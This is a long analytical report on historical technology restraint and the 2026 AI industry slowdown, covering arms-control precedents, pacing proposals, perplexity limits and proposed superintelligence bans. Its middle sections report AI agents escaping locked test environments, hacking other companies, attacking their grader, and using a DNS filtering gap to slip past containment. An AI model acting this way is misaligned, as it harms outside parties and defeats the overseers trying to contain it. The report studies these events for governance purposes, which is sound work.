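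Many of the technologies on Maas's list were unattractive. In the 1900s electric cars sold about as well in the United States as petrol cars, and Maas attributes their decline to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. Gietelink Oldenziel objected in a comment on the essay that poor batteries were a much likelier cause, since battery energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Batteries are surely most of the explanation, and if so, buyers chose the better product and the case is not evidence about restraint. Neither are nuclear-powered aircraft, which were expensive as well as dangerous, or Teller's giant bomb, which was far larger than any military target required. Such cases refute the claim that people build everything they can, which few people believe. The sawmills and the flying shuttle are weak evidence because they were neglected,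 and neglect lasts only until somebody notices the opportunity.

The historical record also makes restraint look rarer than it is. Maas argues that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties, while a weapon that nobody built is barely recorded, if at all. When a government drops a technology because of its risks, people may later assume that it would never have worked. Secret breaches, however, make restraint look more successful than it is. For example, the ban on biological weapons seemed to be working much better than it was until Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989.

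Nobody can calculate a success rate from lists like these, because the compilers looked for successes and did not count the attempts. A fairer test would start with technologies that experts at some past date, such as 1950, considered feasible and valuable, and follow all of them to the present. The lists show only that people sometimes hold back from valuable technologies, not how often they succeed when they try.

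### Does simultaneous invention make restraint futile?

People who think invention is inevitable have their own lists of examples. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published 148 examples of simultaneous discovery in 1922, though critics said they were vague about what counted as the same discovery, according to INSEAD Knowledge. The sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 by 1961. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* concludes from such surveys that two or more independent teams reached almost every significant new technology at about the same time. But the people who compiled these lists also collected examples of what they wanted to explain.

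Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, checked whether anyone besides the inventor had pursued each of about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. He took the inventions from a Wikipedia timeline compiled for a different purpose. For 105 of them, other people had made a serious attempt or at least described a workable design. For 72, more than one effort had succeeded or nearly succeeded.

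Ordinary research overlaps much less. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that estimate how often scientists duplicate each other's work. In a 1966 survey, 1.2 percent of academics said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through their projects, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 percent. A later study of biologists who work out the structure of proteins found overlap in 2.9 percent of cases. If one scientist abandons a discovery and others have a 2 to 3 percent chance of making it each year, the chance that nobody makes it within 20 years is 54 to 67 percent. Clancy suggests that the yearly chance might be 10 percent for an important idea, which would leave only a 12 percent chance that nobody finds it in 20 years.

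These figures suggest that one party holding back alone is unlikely to stop an important technology, as Leo Szilard discovered when Joliot's group published on fission. The figures and the rival telephones of Bell and Gray are much weaker evidence about a collective halt. Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn their attention to a problem. A ban that removes funding and respectability reduces that attention, even though the knowledge remains. Even when two people have the same idea, somebody still has to pay to build it, and a bomb or a frontier AI model costs billions of dollars.

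### The cases compared

The table lists the main attempts at restraint since the Second World War. Durations run to December 2026, and the value entries are judgements of what the technology offered those asked to give it up.

| Restraint | Who held back | Military or commercial value | Capable actors | Breach visible? | Substitutes | Duration and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Nobody | High military | Two at first | Yes, once tested | Large fission bombs | None; Truman overruled his advisers |
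| Nuclear test pause, 1958 | US, Britain, Soviet Union | High military | Three, then France | Yes, except small underground tests | Few | Under 3 years; Soviet Union resumed openly |
| Atmospheric test ban, 1963 | US, Britain, Soviet Union and many others | Low once tests moved underground | Five by 1964 | Yes | Underground tests | 63 years; its members have kept it |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nearly every country | High military | Many more than nine | Partly | Allies' nuclear protection | 58 years; nine countries have the bomb |
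| US biological weapons, 1969 | US | Low, in officials' view | Several | No | Nuclear weapons | 57 years; no proven resumption |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Most countries | Disputed | Many | No | Nuclear weapons, for a few | 54 years; Soviet Union and Iraq cheated |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Biologists | High scientific | Few laboratories | Probably, to colleagues | Other experiments | 7 months; ended as planned |
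| Full nuclear test pause, 1990s | Five main nuclear powers | Moderate military | Eight or nine | Yes, above about a kiloton | Computer models, old data | About 30 years; under strain |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Most countries | Moderate military | Many | Yes for large stocks | Conventional weapons | 33 years; smaller breaches |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Over 100 countries | Low military | Several armies | Yes, if used widely | Other weapons | 31 years; no regular use |
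| Landmines, 1997 | Over 160 countries | High for some borders | Most armies | Usually, once laid | Costlier defences | 28 years before the first of five departures |
| Risky virus research, 2014 | US government as funder | Disputed scientific | 21 projects at first | Partly, through grant reports | Safer experiments | 3 years; replaced by reviews, paused again in 2025 |
| Heritable gene editing, 2015 | Most scientists, many governments | Low so far | Many laboratories | Only if disclosed | Embryo testing | 11 years; one known breach |
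| Autonomous weapons, 2013 | No major military power | High military | Many | Often not | Piloted drones | No halt began; talks continue |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Biologists, some funders | Very low | None yet | Hard to detect | Chemically made molecules | 2 years; nobody could break it yet |

### Conditions that recur

Most of the restraints that lasted for decades required little sacrifice, because the technology was not very useful to the members or they had a substitute. The United States had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones, and the superpowers could still test nuclear weapons underground after 1963. The largest exception is nuclear nonproliferation. Dozens of countries have gone without the most powerful weapon there is, and although American protection helps explain West Germany and Japan, it does not cover them all. Restraints can also become harder to keep. Finland gave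 up landmines when it felt safe but reversed that decision when it no longer did, and Khrushchev resumed nuclear testing during a confrontation over Berlin. Restraints that were easy to accept may therefore be a poor guide to ones that governments will want to escape.

Restraints tend to last better when breaches are easy to detect, but not consistently. Detection probably helped preserve the pause in full nuclear tests. But the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 without hiding it, and the United States seems to have kept its promise on biological weapons although nobody could have checked thoroughly. Visibility matters most when governments want a technology mainly because they fear a rival is developing it, and much less when they want it for its own sake.

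Narrow limits have also tended to do better than broad ones. Negotiators could ban blinding lasers because they still allowed range-finding lasers, and the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty was possible only because it left out underground tests. But a narrow limit may leave most of the danger in place, as that treaty did. The Chemical Weapons Convention is broader and has still achieved a great deal, with the help of inspectors.

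Scharre and Lamberth (2022) studied past arms control to see what might work for military AI. They stress how horrible people find a weapon compared with its military value, and whether social and political conditions make control feasible. Horror clearly helped the campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines, but it did not stop governments from keeping nuclear weapons, so it seems to be decisive only when a weapon's military value is modest.

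Visible harm can create a political opportunity for restraint. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* notes that the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made governments take radical plans for international control of atomic energy seriously, and that future technologies may not give such a clear warning. Even then, governments did not reach an agreement. The recombinant DNA pause and the restraint on mirror life both began before anyone had been hurt. In both cases, the people best able to judge the danger were the ones who would have done the work, and they had no rival to fear.

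Fifteen cases are too few to separate these causes, especially since they often occur together. For example, a weapon of little value usually has good substitutes, and governments accept inspectors more readily when they have little to hide. Still, no restraint in the table has lasted for decades when it required several rivals to give up something that each wanted badly, had no good substitute for and could develop in secret. Frontier AI may come close to that description.

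### How long a restraint is likely to last

Suppose a restraint has the same chance, *h*, of breaking down each year. Its chance of lasting *n* years is then (1 − *h*)ⁿ. If *h* is 5 percent, the chance of lasting 20 years is about 36 percent. If *h* is 2 percent, it is about 67 percent. For a 90 percent chance of lasting 20 years, *h* has to be about half a percent. A small yearly risk can therefore make failure likely over a few decades.

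The number of capable actors matters a great deal if a single breach is enough to end the restraint. If ten countries each have a half-percent chance of breaking a ban in a given year, and they act independently, the ban has almost a 5 percent chance of failing that year. Its chance of lasting 20 years is 37 percent, compared with 90 percent if only one country could break it. The landmine treaty could last so long with so many members partly because it can lose five of them and still protect people elsewhere. A ban on mirror bacteria, however, might fail completely the first time anyone broke it. If a single breach counts as failure, the restraint on heritable gene editing lasted three years, until He Jiankui's experiment.

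Real countries do not act independently. Poland and the Baltic states announced their plans to leave the landmine treaty together, and one country's nuclear test would give others a reason to test too. *h* also varies over time, jumping when a war begins or a hostile government takes office. In *No Losers*, Perkovich blames the decline of nuclear arms control on new technologies, contests among more than two powers, and domestic politics that punish compromise. All three can develop long after governments sign a treaty.

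The risk can also rise steadily if a forbidden technology becomes cheaper to develop, because more people become able to break the ban. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI in this way. It proposes limits on large-scale training, along with restrictions on research that could undermine those limits. A ban with a 2 percent risk of breaking each year for ten years and a 10 percent risk each year for the next ten has a 28 percent chance of lasting all 20 years. An observer who had seen only the first decade might have expected 67 percent.

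Other forces lower the risk that a restraint will break. According to AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, temporary bans tend to persist because the coalition that won them survives while the restricted industry loses money and influence. Investors move elsewhere, and students choose other careers. An old restraint may also look safer partly because the fragile ones have already broken. Age is therefore some evidence of strength, but the landmine treaty was 28 years old when its first members left.

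### What a temporary delay can achieve

Grace criticises treating any delay that cannot last forever as worthless. Even a ban with a 5 percent yearly risk of failure, which will probably not last 20 years, would on average get through about 12 of those years. If scientists use that time to find out whether a danger is real, or governments use it to build a way of checking on each other, the ban can achieve its main purpose before it collapses. The recombinant DNA pause, for example, needed only seven months to produce safety rules.

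Delay also harms people who would have benefited from the technology, which is a serious objection when the technology is a vaccine. A halt in AI might also end in a dangerous burst of progress. Chips would keep improving while companies were not allowed to train larger models, so once the halt ended, companies could make several years' worth of progress very quickly. Researchers call this unused potential a hardware overhang.

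AI Impacts looked for this pattern in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found only one reasonable match. The land speed record hardly moved between 1939 and 1963, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, and then rose very quickly when drivers put jet engines in cars. The rarity of such cases is reassuring, but it is limited evidence about what happens when a ban ends suddenly, because most of the graphs do not involve such a ban.

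Nuclear testing is a more worrying precedent, because the pause that began in 1958 stopped the explosions but not the preparations for the next series. An AI agreement that limited training compute but not algorithmic progress would have the same weakness.

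## The AI companies' attempt to slow down in 2026

In 2023 thousands of people asked AI developers to pause, but the developers carried on. In 2026 two leading AI companies halted some of their training, and their chief executives asked for rules that would slow the whole industry. The halts were short, and both companies released stronger models in the same months.

### The 2023 letter and Anthropic's promise

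On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to agree on safety rules. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop voluntarily. Elon Musk signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers.

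No leading developer announced a pause after the open letter of March 2023. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2 and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he also criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. OpenAI may therefore have kept to the letter's terms for a while without agreeing to them.

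Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying them to learn how to control later models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a reasonable objection as far as laboratory research is concerned, but six months would also have been useful for other work, such as finding ways for outsiders to check what a company was training. Three years later, employees of AI companies were still asking for such tools.

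Anthropic made a narrower promise in September 2023. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures, whatever its rivals did. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026, less than two and a half years later, and had never announced a pause under it. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that such commitments no longer made sense if competitors were racing ahead. The Next Web also describes the company as weakening its pledge so that it could keep pace with rivals. Both accounts directly support the competition claim.

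### A summer of warnings

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how far AI had taken over the work of building AI. It reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic did not think recursive self-improvement was inevitable, but warned that it could arrive before most institutions were ready. It wanted the world to keep the option of slowing down. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic would pause only if the other frontier companies verifiably did the same. In a policy essay that month, Amodei wrote that AI models already posed hacking risks, that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might come not long after.

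Within weeks, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted on their own to escape a locked testing environment and reach the internet. They had hacked into at least two other companies: Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. Axios reports that the agents were trying to raise their score on a test of their hacking ability. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

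According to Amodei, many agents had worked together, attacking targets unrelated to their task and sacrificing themselves so the group could succeed. They also tried to break into the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same tendencies could take over huge numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

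The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The signatories wanted American backing for international work on technical and institutional tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a saved copy. Willison (2026) later counted 1,324.

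Many of the signatories were senior, including Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Schulman said he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. According to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. The statement had the backing of people who ran the research, whereas Leo Szilard had struggled in 1939 to win over physicists from the fringes of one department.

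### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

By early September Altman was discussing a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. He raised the idea at a staff meeting, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning about the threat to humanity. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September.

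Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what badly behaved agents could do. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies spent the time learning to control them. He had responded to the 2023 letter by asking what to do with the time. His answer now was that current models were capable enough to be worth studying.

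He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He ranked possible international agreements from easiest to hardest: a ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons, testing before release, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a general slowdown or pause. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles, because each country would keep most of its strategic advantage.

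Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the idea within hours, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, and the White House was hostile to it. Musk had signed the 2023 letter but started an AI company the same year, so his agreement was weak evidence that he would slow down.

Altman was the most specific. In a statement quoted by Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he wrote, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'." He expected progress to stay rapid, but to be slower than it could be because safety checks take time. OpenAI had begun to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before any large round of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) that it expected to make a model much more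 capable. Two weeks later, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce such documentation before continuing any frontier run. It admitted that it could not yet make the arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, and called full safety cases an aspiration.

### What the companies held back

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some frontier training and moving resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). At the start of September, Anthropic revealed that it had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Its models had escaped from tests run by another organisation. The tests deliberately left out the usual safeguards against hacking, and the network isolation was misconfigured.

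Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and temporarily stopped developing new product features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet security conditions before returning to its previous work. A pause is usually better designed if it ends when conditions are met rather than on a set date, but Anthropic both set the conditions and judged whether it had met them.

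OpenAI halted work again after an incident on 20 September. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, gives the fullest account. An agent in a training environment was supposed to look up information without open access to the internet. When it could not reach a search engine directly, it exploited a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. The automatic means of stopping the agent failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

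The September halt lasted until 1 October. It covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, and internal work in which those models used tools. ChatGPT and the company's other public services continued as usual. OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the escape had happened, although that run had already been penalising attempts to escape. It closed the gap with two independent layers of protection and said that it might pause again. This was the closest the companies came to a true moratorium in 2026, but it resembled an airline grounding its planes to repair a fault, with no intention of flying less afterwards.

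The other early step was to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other groups in November. Evaluators could reveal whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, though they don't slow anything down themselves. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution cautioned that such auditing remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies make their commitments definite and public (Huamani and Chan 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

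On 30 November Amodei announced further steps, which he called experiments rather than permanent commitments. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security, joining dozens who had already moved. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the filters that detect misuse.

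### Progress during the slowdown

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra shortly before Amodei's September essay and had released GPT-6.2 by November. Google described its new Gemini 4 Argon in October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it announced its pause on releases. Users of these companies' products who didn't follow the news might not have noticed a slowdown.

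The best public measure of the pace comes from OpenAI, which in November published scores for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. The scores show how well each model predicted a fixed sample of the company's code that had been kept out of training. They are given as log-perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a note for METR, fitted two straight lines to the scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

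These figures do not prove that the pauses had no effect, because the acceleration began before any of them, progress might have been even faster without them, and the scores come from one company and one kind of text. But pausing for a few weeks makes little difference to a trend that has sped up sevenfold, and nobody has published evidence that frontier AI as a whole slowed down in the autumn.

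### A legal speed limit

Alongside the voluntary steps, Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, submit to testing by the government or licensed outsiders, and admit embedded evaluators. Authorities could block training as well as releases. Companies could not take models past certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

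The newest element was a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could help improve the next one. Amodei pointed out that companies have used AI in small ways for years to build better AI, for example to write code that filters data, so a law could not simply forbid self-improvement. He wanted to prevent the extreme case, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

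A fixed wait matters more as development speeds up. If a company needs six months to produce each new generation, a 14-day wait adds about 8 percent. If AI shortened development to 14 days, the same wait would double the time between generations. A waiting period therefore has little effect at first but sets a minimum length for each cycle, provided that every significant improvement triggers it. Companies could still do research with older models during the wait. The rule also depends on a distinction between safety research and capability research that companies may find easy to blur, since a technique that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful.

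### Limits on capability, and how to measure it

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than have people lose control of the future. They also argued that cautious companies needed shared rules to avoid falling behind, and said that OpenAI's September halt had come "at a real competitive cost".

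Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen to a company that didn't, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In a commentary with the same title as their essay, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because Altman and Brockman did say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but no company can break the limit until somebody sets a number for it.

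Their suggested yardstick was perplexity, which Pachocki had put forward eight days earlier. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came in position *i*, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*

and its perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure of the next token as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

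Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge body of text, so how well it predicts text is a good guide to how far AI has advanced. He expected models to gain further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he did not know which ones. He also expected models to become harder to monitor by reading their written reasoning. He therefore wanted companies to agree not to pass a common limit until they had developed something specific, such as a successor to that kind of monitoring.

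Different companies' scores are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide the same text into many more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage, the sum in the formula, is 120. The average loss is 1.2 if the passage is divided into 100 tokens but 0.8 if it is divided into 150, although the model has predicted the passage equally well. Anthropic would therefore appear much closer to a fixed limit than it was. Companies could solve this particular problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

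Kaplan's objections are more fundamental. He welcomed Pachocki's figures, published Anthropic's own in return, and thinks the measure is excellent for research. But as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the measure covers only pretraining and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

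A limit on perplexity alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Kaplan also worries that companies could game the measure, or spend their time below the limit finding better training methods and then advance very quickly once the limit rose. Soviet weapons designers used the test pause that began in 1958 in a similar way. Pachocki had allowed for some of this by proposing limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". The two companies agree on more than a reader of their essays might think, but they still have to decide what the other measurements should be.

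### Critics who want more

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, used a model of AI progress to estimate what these measures would achieve. He considers them a step in the right direction. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives median estimates of the delay to two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work:

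| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

In Lifland's model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic will continue its other research. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All these estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it applies to every small improvement. Still, they suggest that the pretraining delay would achieve the least, although it sounded like the largest measure.

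Lifland thinks the world needs many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing.

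The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally, whatever competitors do. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes that six more generations of models will take Anthropic past the point where it could stop them. Waiting 14 days each time would gain 84 days, and he considers even that optimistic. After Amodei's September essay, he had compared the plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

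Amodei answers that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His case against Häggström depends mostly on the belief that companies can build it safely. If nobody can yet build superintelligence safely, beating an authoritarian state to it gains little, and the benefits may never come. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also questions Amodei's "race to the top", in which Anthropic leads by example and rivals copy its safety practices. To lead, Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence,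 which encourages others to do the same.

### Critics who suspect the motives or the method

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that under Amodei's plan a few powerful companies in one country would agree on standards for everybody and on how fast the technology should advance. He particularly disliked exempting them from competition law. Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez has interests of his own, but the worry is reasonable. It applies less to the proposed law, which would bind only companies near the frontier and leave the decisions to a public agency.

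Others point to Anthropic's timing. It published its June warning three days after filing to sell shares to the public, according to Tech Trenches, and its share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the voluntary steps. Investors evidently did not expect the steps to cost much. O'Callahan (2026), who signed the July statement, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone he knows who signed it was sincere, and suspects that some critics look for hidden motives because the alternative is frightening. He may well be right about his colleagues, but a company can sincerely warn of danger and still prefer the restraints that cost it least.

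Competition law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they offer, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 did not face this obstacle, because they were not selling anything. Amodei accepted that some forms of coordination would need government support, and asked for a narrow exemption. Altman thought companies could begin without one. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to prefer steps that each company takes alone, and competition keeps those steps small.

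Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks a pause would be a mistake because companies would eventually have to resume from a worse position. This could happen if rivals caught up in the meantime, or if a hardware overhang allowed a sudden jump in capabilities. His argument is good against a long pause by one company or country with no plan for using the time. It is weaker against a joint pause, or one that produces something useful. The recombinant DNA pause left biologists better placed, because they resumed with safety rules and public confidence they had lacked before.

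### How much restraint this was

None of the companies gave up developing advanced AI. OpenAI's halt was an eleven-day moratorium on its most advanced work, and it ended when the company had dealt with the fault that caused it. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a form of pacing, but its effect is slight on Lifland's estimates. The pretraining delay postpones one project while the research behind it continues. Evaluators' access to a company's training is perhaps the most valuable change, because any larger agreement would need something like it, but so far there is very little restraint for them to verify.

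The events do count against the strictest form of the competition claim, that no company can hold back alone. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work while their rivals were free to continue, and neither appears to have fallen behind the leading companies. They accepted delays of days or weeks, while the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, but it wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. The difference is a rough measure of how much competition limits Anthropic's willingness to wait. Its pretraining delay will soon provide a better test, because in January the company will have to decide whether to start the run or keep waiting, with no guarantee that OpenAI or Google will wait too.

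## Proposed laws and treaties to ban superintelligence

The legal waiting period that Amodei wants for frontier companies is one of the milder rules now under discussion. Others would require a licence to train large models, halt frontier training or ban superintelligence outright. The table lists the options from least to most restrictive.

| Option | What people give up | Who would enforce it | What counts as a breach |
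|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on named uses | Particular harmful applications | Police and courts; other members, if there is a treaty | Using a model for a forbidden purpose, such as designing a biological weapon |
| Limit on recursive self-improvement | Some of the speed of AI research | A regulator with evaluators inside the companies | Using a new model to build its successor too soon, or with too little human control |
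| Licensing above a threshold | The freedom to build without permission | A national licensing agency | Training or releasing a model above the threshold without a licence |
| Halt to frontier training | More powerful general models, for a time | National agencies, with foreign inspectors if there is a treaty | Any training run above the limit |
| Ban on superintelligence | The most capable AI, permanently or until strict conditions are met | The same bodies | Building superintelligence, or taking a forbidden step towards it |

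A ban on specific uses of AI does not restrict the technology itself. The United States and China took a small step toward such a ban in 2024, when they agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bans on uses are hard to check because, like the Biological Weapons Convention, they separate legal from illegal work by its purpose. They also do little about AI that causes harm on its own, as OpenAI's agents did in July, because nobody chose the forbidden use.

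Amodei's waiting period would slow recursive self-improvement. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, the organiser of the 2023 letter asking for a pause, wants every country to halt recursive self-improvement (Aguirre 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Either rule has to define how much AI research an AI system may do. A breach would happen on a company's own computers, so a regulator could hardly detect one without on-site evaluators or employees willing to report it.

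Licensing rules can apply above a threshold of capability or of training compute. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 Senate bill that covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. With a compute threshold, a company knows before training a model whether the rule applies. A capability threshold is closer to the danger, but nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do, so regulators might discover a breach only once the dangerous model exists. But compute thresholds go out of date. Under the Senate bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it.

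A halt to frontier training can use the same kind of threshold without offering a licence. Governments could also stop the construction of data centres. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to do this (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The halt would last until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that expressly ended it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Inspectors could easily spot a breach, since a large building site is hard to hide. But companies could keep training models on the chips they already had, and the halt would also hold back harmless uses of AI.

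### The Sanders bill

Sanders went further on 23 September, when he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence in the United States and immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would have to submit plans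 before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public.

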